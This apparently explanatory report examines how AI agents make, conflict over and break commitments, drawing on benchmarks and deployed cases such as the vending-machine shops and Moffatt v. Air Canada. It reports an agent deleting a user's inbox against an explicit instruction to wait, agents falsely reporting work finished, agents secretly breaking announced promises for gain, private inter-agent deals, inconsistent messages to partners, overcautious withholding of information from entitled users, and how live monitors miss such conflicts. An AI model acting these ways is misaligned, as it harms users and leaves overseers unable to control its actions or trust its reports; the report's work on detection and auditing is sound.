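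| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret, but it failed to give the information to about 40% of the people entitled to it. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 served authorized users 99.5% of the time when they were alone and 60.3% of the time when other users were taking part. An agent this cautious might not tell Maya that she is double-booked.

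Secrets also leaked as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. This matters for conflicting commitments because people who lose a booking tend to ask why more than once. The score counts only disclosed secrets and explicit grants of access, so it would miss a hint that let Ben guess the truth.

### Choosing between instructions and having promised both

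In Yang and colleagues' example of the first scenario, a chief executive tells the agent to halt work on a new model, while an engineer wants the work to continue and asks for progress updates on a personal blog. The agent sees both requests at once and answers in a single turn. It should follow the chief executive and refuse the engineer.

If the agent promised the engineer on Monday to publish an update on Friday, and the chief executive's order to stop arrives on Wednesday, stopping may still be right, but the agent owes the engineer a warning before Friday. Muses-Bench can't test this because its instruction scenario contains no earlier promises. Ranking people by authority also doesn't help when the agent has promised two analysts of equal rank the only test server for the same morning.

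Models still carry out conflicting instructions less reliably than consistent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2% of requirements when the users' requests agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. Models also rarely mention such conflicts. In *Position, Role or Label?*, which tested 14 open models, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the one listed first in 72% to 95% of these replies. Which user's request an agent carries out may therefore depend on the order in which the harness lists the requests.

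### Finding a time for everyone

The meeting scenario is the closest of the three to reconciling commitments, because the agent has to satisfy several people's constraints together. If Aᵢ is the set of times when required participant i is free, a meeting is possible only if the sets have at least one time in common:

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ≠ ∅.

This is easy to compute once the agent has all the sets. In half of the 216 cases, participants state their availability at the start, and in the other half the agent has to ask for some of it. GLM-5.3, the best model, arranged 85.2% of meetings when availability was stated at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask.

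One failure by Llama 3 70B shows how an agent can create a conflict by confirming too early. The model proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. Four accepted. Oliver could manage 11:00 or 13:00, and Rupert only 11:00 or 14:00. Both could make 11:00, so the agent should have asked the other four whether they could too. Instead, it announced that everyone had agreed on 10:30 and told Rupert that the time worked for him. This committed it to a meeting that a required participant had said he couldn't attend.

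Most failures probably came from difficulty keeping track of what each person had said rather than from incompatible calendars. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a single organizer who answered for everybody from the same calendars. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 94.4% when availability was known from the start, so a suitable time existed in at least 94.4% of those cases. Across four models, having one organizer raised success by 15 to 32 percentage points.

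The absolute figures depend on the language model that plays the participants. When a weaker model played them, success rates for three tested models fell by 3 to 28 points. Success also fell as groups grew from two people towards twenty.

### Partner agents with compatible tasks

When each person has a separate agent, there may be no single place to compare all the promises. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents on planning physical tasks, found that messages between agents only partly made up for the loss of a central view. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Agents may also fail to pass on what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes widely used models that withheld information from partners, even though sharing it had no downside for them and they were instructed to maximize the group's revenue.

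*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of coding agents. Each agent must add one feature to its own copy of the same codebase, and sees only its own feature's description. The agents can message each other at any time. At the end, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The features in the 652 tasks usually require changes to the same code, but they are compatible. The researchers confirmed this by writing combined versions that pass all the tests.

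Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts (where both agents change the same lines in different ways) but made no significant difference to success. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51.5% of other runs. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do, such as which parameter values to use.

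The researchers read the logs of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share of the 50 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs about the partner | 42% | One agent announces where it will add code, and the other works as if that code won't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and reports it finished, but the merged program lacks it |
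| Poor communication | 26% | One agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

These are shares of failures, not of all runs, and they are rough because there were only 50 cases. They also don't measure incompatible commitments, because both features could always fit into one program. When the agents accepted the task, they could have kept the commitments they later broke. The promised check at lines 100–104 is closer to the false completion reports described earlier, except that here the partner also couldn't open the other copy to look.

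Even when the features were compatible, the agents could still make conflicting plans for adding them. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent warning its partner not to add a section of code because that would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. A program that compared the two agents' stated edits could have flagged the conflict before either finished.

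### Results with later models

Newer models have narrowed the gap. The benchmark's own site, CooperBench (2026), reports results for GPT-5.5 from May 2026:

| Set-up | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Two equal agents that can exchange code | 329 of 645 (51%) |
| One agent that builds both features | 362 of 652 (56%) |
| A lead and a member with a shared task list and notes | 390 of 636 (61%) |

Letting the agents exchange code solved one problem but created another, because in 32% of pairs the agents copied each other's changes until both had the same version, which contained only one of the features. Shared records seem to have helped the teams that had a lead. In a smaller test, these teams passed 31 of 50 tasks with all their tools, 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the shared notes.

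*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system in which agents turn lessons from past problems into rules that the software enforces passed 371 of 469 tasks (79.1%). They excluded another 183 tasks as broken, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others. On 47 tasks where all agents used the same model, the system's pairs of agents passed 28 and a single agent passed 26, a difference too small to show that two agents are better than one.

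Du and colleagues' rules also cover what happens to an agreement when one of the agents leaves. In a separate software test, the researchers gave new agents the rules an earlier team had developed. The new agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of checks without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read them, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them.

A shared store helps only if agents write to it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra coordinated through a shared store in all 50 valid runs, while a Google Pro-tier model never did. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote to the store, rather than whether they read it. A detector that relies on a shared store can therefore miss conflicts when an agent doesn't record its plans.

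### Declaring work before editing

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that belong to different people, none of whom is in charge of the others. In its stricter mode, an agent must announce what it intends to do before changing anything. The announcement gives the objective, the files or other resources involved, a priority and an expiry time. A program called the coordinator compares the announcements and reports any overlap.

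In one demonstration, Alice's agent plans to fix a security bug and Bob's agent plans to remove duplicated code:

| File | Alice's agent | Bob's agent | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| auth.py | Will edit | Will edit | Yes |
| auth_middleware.py | Will edit | Will edit | Yes |
| models.py | – | Will edit | No |

The coordinator reports the two shared files before either agent edits them. Both agents then suggest that the security fix go first. After Alice's agent finishes, Bob's agent submits changes based on the old files. The coordinator rejects them because each submission must identify the version it started from. Bob's agent then redoes its work on the new version.

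If the agents disagree, either side can pass the conflict to an arbiter, such as a manager. Before then, only the owners of the work or an arbiter can settle it, and afterwards only the person it was passed to or an arbiter can. If nobody decides in time, the coordinator blocks new changes to the disputed files.

An overlap is only a sign of a possible conflict. Alice's and Bob's plans were compatible once the agents agreed on an order. Plans can also conflict without sharing a file, as when one agent changes a function to return seconds instead of minutes while another writes code elsewhere that expects minutes. MPAC has categories for reporting such conflicts but leaves whoever builds the coordinator to decide how to find them.

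The evidence so far concerns speed. In a single comparison, three agents reviewed code in 27 seconds with MPAC and 132 seconds without it. The agents without MPAC had to work one after another, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the announcements. It also doesn't measure how many conflicts the coordinator misses. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes similar declarations for coding agents, but its larger test, on 30 pairs of features from Khatua and colleagues' benchmark, was only planned.

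Announcements can also reveal too much. If Ana's agent announced a meeting about closing Ben's team, Ben's agent would see it. For confidential work, the coordinator could read every announcement but tell each agent only which of its own items overlap with something else.

### Agreements over a shared machine

Agents can also make promises to each other that their users know nothing about. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents shared one machine for running programs. Each agent had its own task, usually with a 25-minute deadline and 1,000 credits to bid for time on the machine. Before each round, the agents could exchange private messages, and then they voted on the order. They did this for up to four tasks in a row.

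The agents' instructions were to decide mainly by price, but recent large models also made deals. Language-model judges sorted the rounds by behaviour:

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading favours | 19% | 13% | 18% | 21% |
| Forming a lasting alliance | 14% | 10% | 27% | 16% |
| Giving up a better option for an ally | 11% | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| Reopening an agreed order | 21% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

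Smaller models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none of the first three behaviours. GLM-5.3 stopped making such deals when it had no memory of earlier rounds. Some agents kept a deal even when it meant losing a better slot, and one wrote that a real commitment has to hold even when keeping it requires a sacrifice.

Keeping such a promise can conflict with the agent's commitment to its user. For example, suppose an agent needs 10 minutes on the machine and its user's deadline is in 12 minutes, but it has promised to let another agent go first for 5 minutes. If it waits, it will finish after 15 minutes, so it has to break one of the two commitments. A detector that reads only the user's instructions would miss this conflict, because the other promise is in a private message between agents. Kumar and colleagues haven't yet measured whether such deals cause missed deadlines, so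 it is unknown how often this happens.

In less than 1% of GLM-5.2's rounds, the judges found that the agent had told two partners inconsistent things in separate private conversations. They found this in no other model's rounds. Each conversation could look normal by itself, so an auditor would need access to both.

### Broken for gain or overlooked

A creditor who gets nothing may suspect that the agent broke its promise deliberately. The games that Shi and colleagues used isolate this kind of breach, because players could always take the action they had announced. In one game, three players each have five tokens. A program multiplies the tokens they contribute by 1.5 and splits the result equally. If all three contribute everything, each receives 7.5. If one player announces a contribution of five but secretly gives nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with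 10, which is 2.5 more than for keeping the promise, and the others get 5 each.

Shi and colleagues sorted the breaches by who would gain if the other players kept their word. Each rate below covers only situations where that kind of breach was possible.

| Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often the models broke their word this way |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | No harm | 72.9% |
| Gains | Harm | 38.4% |
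| No gain | Benefit | 27.7% |
| No gain | No benefit | 19.3% |

The models broke commitments much more often when doing so benefited them without harming the group, so the breaches weren't random. But each model was instructed to maximize its own payout, and an agent with different instructions might behave differently.

A language-model judge also rated the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches on a scale from no mention of the announcement to an explicit plan to exploit its secrecy. For most models, the majority of breaches received low ratings. Shi and colleagues conclude that most breaches look like unreflective pursuit of payoff rather than deliberate deception. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have considered the announcement without mentioning it.

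Several kinds of evidence in a trajectory help to separate a deliberate breach from a conflict that the agent overlooked:

| Question | Overlooked conflict | Deliberate breach for gain |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agent still have kept all its promises just before the breach? | No | Often yes |
| Does its reasoning mention the earlier promise? | No, or it wrongly assumes that both fit | Yes, and it weighs the gain from breaking it |
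| Did the agent or its user gain from the breach? | Not necessarily | Usually |
| What did it tell the creditor? | It reported the problem once it noticed | Nothing, or something it knew to be false |

The first question is usually the most informative, because a program can answer it from the stock, calendar and other promises without interpreting the agent's motives. If every promise could still be kept, incompatibility doesn't explain the breach, though forgetting might. Otherwise, the agent may have knowingly made promises that conflicted, for example by promising the same hour to two people because it expected one of them to cancel. So the auditor also needs to check what the agent knew when it made the second promise.

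The fact that an agent looked up its earlier promise doesn't prove intent, as the double-booked lantern in the rental shop shows. Silence towards the creditor is also ambiguous when the agent has a secret to keep, as it did with Ben.

If the log doesn't show why the agent broke its promise, a developer can rerun the decision several times with the gain removed, for instance by making both bookings equally profitable. If the agent then keeps its promise much more often, the gain was probably part of the reason for breaking it. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, the developer can remind it of the earlier promise and see whether it still accepts the new one.

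## Evidence from deployed agents

Accounts of conflicting promises by deployed agents come from developers' reports, news stories, social media posts and, in one case, a tribunal decision. Real businesses rarely have a program like the simulated rental shop's, which compared every promise with the stock each evening.

### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses, did the physical work. Claudius was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

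Claudius often made promises that worked against its goal of making a profit. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold some for less than it had paid. A single sale at a loss doesn't conflict with making a profit, because other sales can cover it. Under a rule against selling below cost, each quote below cost would be a breach, and a program could detect the breach by comparing the quote with the supplier's price before the agent sent it.

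Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes. One of them questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of the shop's customers. Claudius then announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Its commitments were compatible, since it could have kept its word by refusing the next request, but it broke its resolution. A ledger entry for the announcement would have exposed the breach as soon as Claudius issued another code.

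On 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This promise did not conflict with the agent's other commitments, but no software agent could keep it. Checking the promise against the agent's tools would have caught the problem immediately.

### Half a million dollars of orders

The clearest case of incompatible commitments comes from Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold store credit at $1 per $50, and one customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit.

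After someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for help. It estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40 and a balance of about $1,001. These figures may be wrong, because the agent still described the $1,000 as a cash injection. The agent later cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

The orders conflicted over money, which they all drew from the same balance. The Cybertruck order was a minimal conflict set by itself, because the agent could not have afforded the truck even with no other orders. Cheaper orders conflicted only when their total cost exceeded the balance. The store credit was a conditional commitment that would cost the shop money only if the customer spent it. A running total of open orders and unspent credit would have exceeded the balance as soon as the agent accepted the Cybertruck order. The budget check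 proposed for hotel bookings, which reserves the maximum cost before accepting an offer, would have blocked that order.

Andon Labs monitored these agents, but its system was poorly suited to finding such conflicts. Other language models processed the agents' messages in short, overlapping windows and checked them for clear misalignment or harmful content. Staff also periodically gave longer stretches of the log to a reasoning model. Two promises made weeks apart would usually fall into different windows, despite the overlap. Andon Labs acknowledges that the live monitors often lacked the context to determine whether an agent's statements were true.

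### Procedures that reduced the problem

The second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, describes several changes that made the business more successful. Most of them are relevant to preventing conflicting commitments, although Anthropic did not design them for that purpose.

| Change | Problem it makes less likely |
|---|---|
| Claudius checks prices and delivery times before quoting | Promising an unrealistic price or date |
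| The stock list always shows what each item cost | Selling below cost |
| A database records customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | Losing track of an earlier order |
| Customers can pay before the shop orders | Buying goods that the customer then refuses |
| Claudius can set reminders | Forgetting a promised action |

Anthropic considers the checks Claudius made before quoting to be among the most effective changes. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. It's hard to say how much the checks contributed, because Anthropic also moved to newer models, rewrote the instructions and added other tools, and the employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

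A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less helpful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Credits are worse for a commitment ledger than discounts because they stay open until the customer spends them, whereas a discount is over once the customer has paid. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, which is a reason not to rely on a copy of an agent to review its promises.

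Neither agent objected when an employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be bought in January. The chief executive agent drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the shop would pay the difference if the market price rose and the employee would pay it if the price fell. The agent dropped the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agents' log contained the offer and its terms, but comparing them with other promises would not have revealed the conflict with the law, because the law was not in the log.

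Better procedures didn't make the agents robust against people who wanted to trick them. According to the AI Incident Database, a similar machine installed at the *Wall Street Journal* in mid-November 2025 reportedly began losing money within days. Anthropic had invited the reporters to test it. The agents seem to do better with ordinary customers. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. His assessment is about business performance and doesn't include a count of kept or broken promises.

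### A shop and a café in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave agents more responsibility by letting them run businesses. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, took charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000.

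Several news reports describe what went wrong. SFist (2026) covers the shop's opening, and *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a dismissal there in August. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS) and *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) cover the café.

| What happened | Kind of failure | Record that would have exposed it | Earliest warning |
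|---|---|---|---|
| Luna opened the shop but forgot to schedule staff (SFist) | Promise with no preparation | Opening hours next to the staff schedule | When Luna set the hours |
| Luna wrote an attendance policy and lost track of it, while an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan) | Forgotten rule | The policy next to the attendance record | When the lateness first broke the policy |
| Mona missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times (PYMNTS) | Missed deadline | Ordering deadlines next to stock levels | Before each deadline |
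| Mona ordered bread too late on some days, and the baristas took sandwiches off the menu (Landymore) | Missed deadline | The menu next to bread orders | Before the ordering deadline |

Moneywise places the missing staff schedule on the shop's second day.

In each case, the commitments were compatible at first. Luna could have scheduled someone, and Mona could have ordered the bread. But missing a deadline can make a promise impossible to keep later. Once the wholesaler's deadline had passed, the café could serve its full menu only by finding another supplier. Mona placed emergency orders with a grocery delivery service, which cost more. Keeping the full menu also required a barista to come in for a 5 a.m. delivery.

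Mona's mistakes also took up suppliers' time. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona often responded to a mistake by sending suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. Willison considers it unethical to run experiments that take up other people's time, and argues that a person should stay involved whenever an agent's actions affect outsiders.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona made odd purchases, such as 6,000 napkins, because records of earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could read. That would also fit Luna's failure to apply its attendance policy. Luna issued warnings and arranged training for months, and applied the policy only after Andon Labs told it to search its stored memory, where the policy had remained. A program that compared each late arrival with the policy would not have depended on Luna to search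 for it.

Some of Mona's successful deals also belong in a ledger. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for a free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Selling the same pastry's name to a second company during those months would create a conflict. The coffees are harder to assess, because the café owes them only when people bring in the codes. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the cost of running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. If the café closed before all the codes were redeemed, it would owe coffees it could no longer serve.

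### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost more than 200 emails to an AI agent that was supposed to ask before acting. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a person's computer and accounts. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a test inbox before Yue connected it to her main one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

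A screenshot reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the agent instead ran a command labelled a "nuclear option", meant to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue tried repeatedly to stop the agent from her phone, then ran to the computer and shut it down there.

The agent had a standing commitment to delete nothing without approval, and it adopted the subgoal of clearing out old mail. It could have satisfied both by listing the emails and waiting for approval, but it chose to delete at once. The conflict was therefore avoidable, like the one in the deleted spreadsheet case.

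It is less clear whether the subgoal displaced the commitment, which would suggest that the agent had both in view and favoured the newer one. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports Yue's explanation that the large inbox triggered compaction and the agent lost the instruction when its history was condensed. If so, nothing in the text the agent was reading conflicted with the subgoal. This explanation is plausible because agents in the experiment described earlier began deleting emails after a summary left out a similar instruction.

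A lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue sent new messages. The agent may not have read them until its commands had finished. It later admitted breaking the instruction and apologized, but this is weak evidence that the instruction was in its context during the deletion, since Yue's messages may have reminded it.

OpenClaw keeps session files on the machine that runs its central process, according to its *Session management deep dive*. These files could help settle whether the instruction survived in the condensed history, since an investigator could compare that history with Yue's original message.

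A live check could have raised an alarm at two points. At compaction, a program could have compared the summary with a separate list of standing instructions. Later, it could have blocked the first deletion because Yue had not approved it. The second check is safer because it works even if the instructions are no longer in the model's context. But the agent deleted the mail with typed commands, so the program would have had to recognize which commands delete mail.

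### A promise against company policy

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a chatbot that offered a customer a fare reduction the airline's policy ruled out. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that said the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused his request.

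The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02. Negligent misrepresentation requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

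Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site over another.

The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, and it measured the loss as the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares. It did not enforce the chatbot's promise as a contract, but the ruling cost the airline about as much as keeping the promise would have. A company therefore can't assume that its internal policy overrides what its agent has told a customer. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, but describes it as a reminder that companies remain liable for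 what their AI tools do.

If company rules count as commitments, the promise and the policy were incompatible, because paying the refund would break the policy and refusing it would break the promise. No one could have detected this from the chat log alone, since the answer looks reasonable until it is compared with the policy page. Air Canada could have made that comparison before any customer used the chatbot. Correcting the answer would have cost nothing until Moffatt booked, but the airline conceded that the wording was misleading only on 8 February 2023, almost three months after the booking, when Moffatt had already sent a screenshot.

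The Air Canada case is useful for deciding what a company may owe after a conflicting promise. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence of how often language models make such promises.

### Why these cases give no rate

None of these accounts gives the number of conflicts or the number of commitments the agent made, both of which are needed to calculate a conflict rate. Andon Labs' 2025 report comes closest, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, but it doesn't include the number of orders or promises the agents accepted.

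The cases are also unusual because many of the vending machines' customers were deliberately trying to make the agents misbehave. Andon Labs reports that most deployments saw several attempts a day. These attempts probably produced more absurd promises than an ordinary shop would see. But a double booking that an employee quietly fixes is unlikely to reach a newspaper, so ordinary conflicts may be more common than the published cases suggest. Several of the models are also old. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and has since released much more capable models.

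Outsiders usually see only selected parts of the logs. Andon Labs shortened the conversations in its report and left out messages it considered irrelevant, which could include an earlier promise. In *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna describes the shop's first 13 days and mentions consignment deals, in which a shop sells goods that still belong to the supplier. Each deal creates obligations to a supplier, but an agent's description of its work is less reliable evidence than the contracts and sales records, especially because agents often overstate what they have done.
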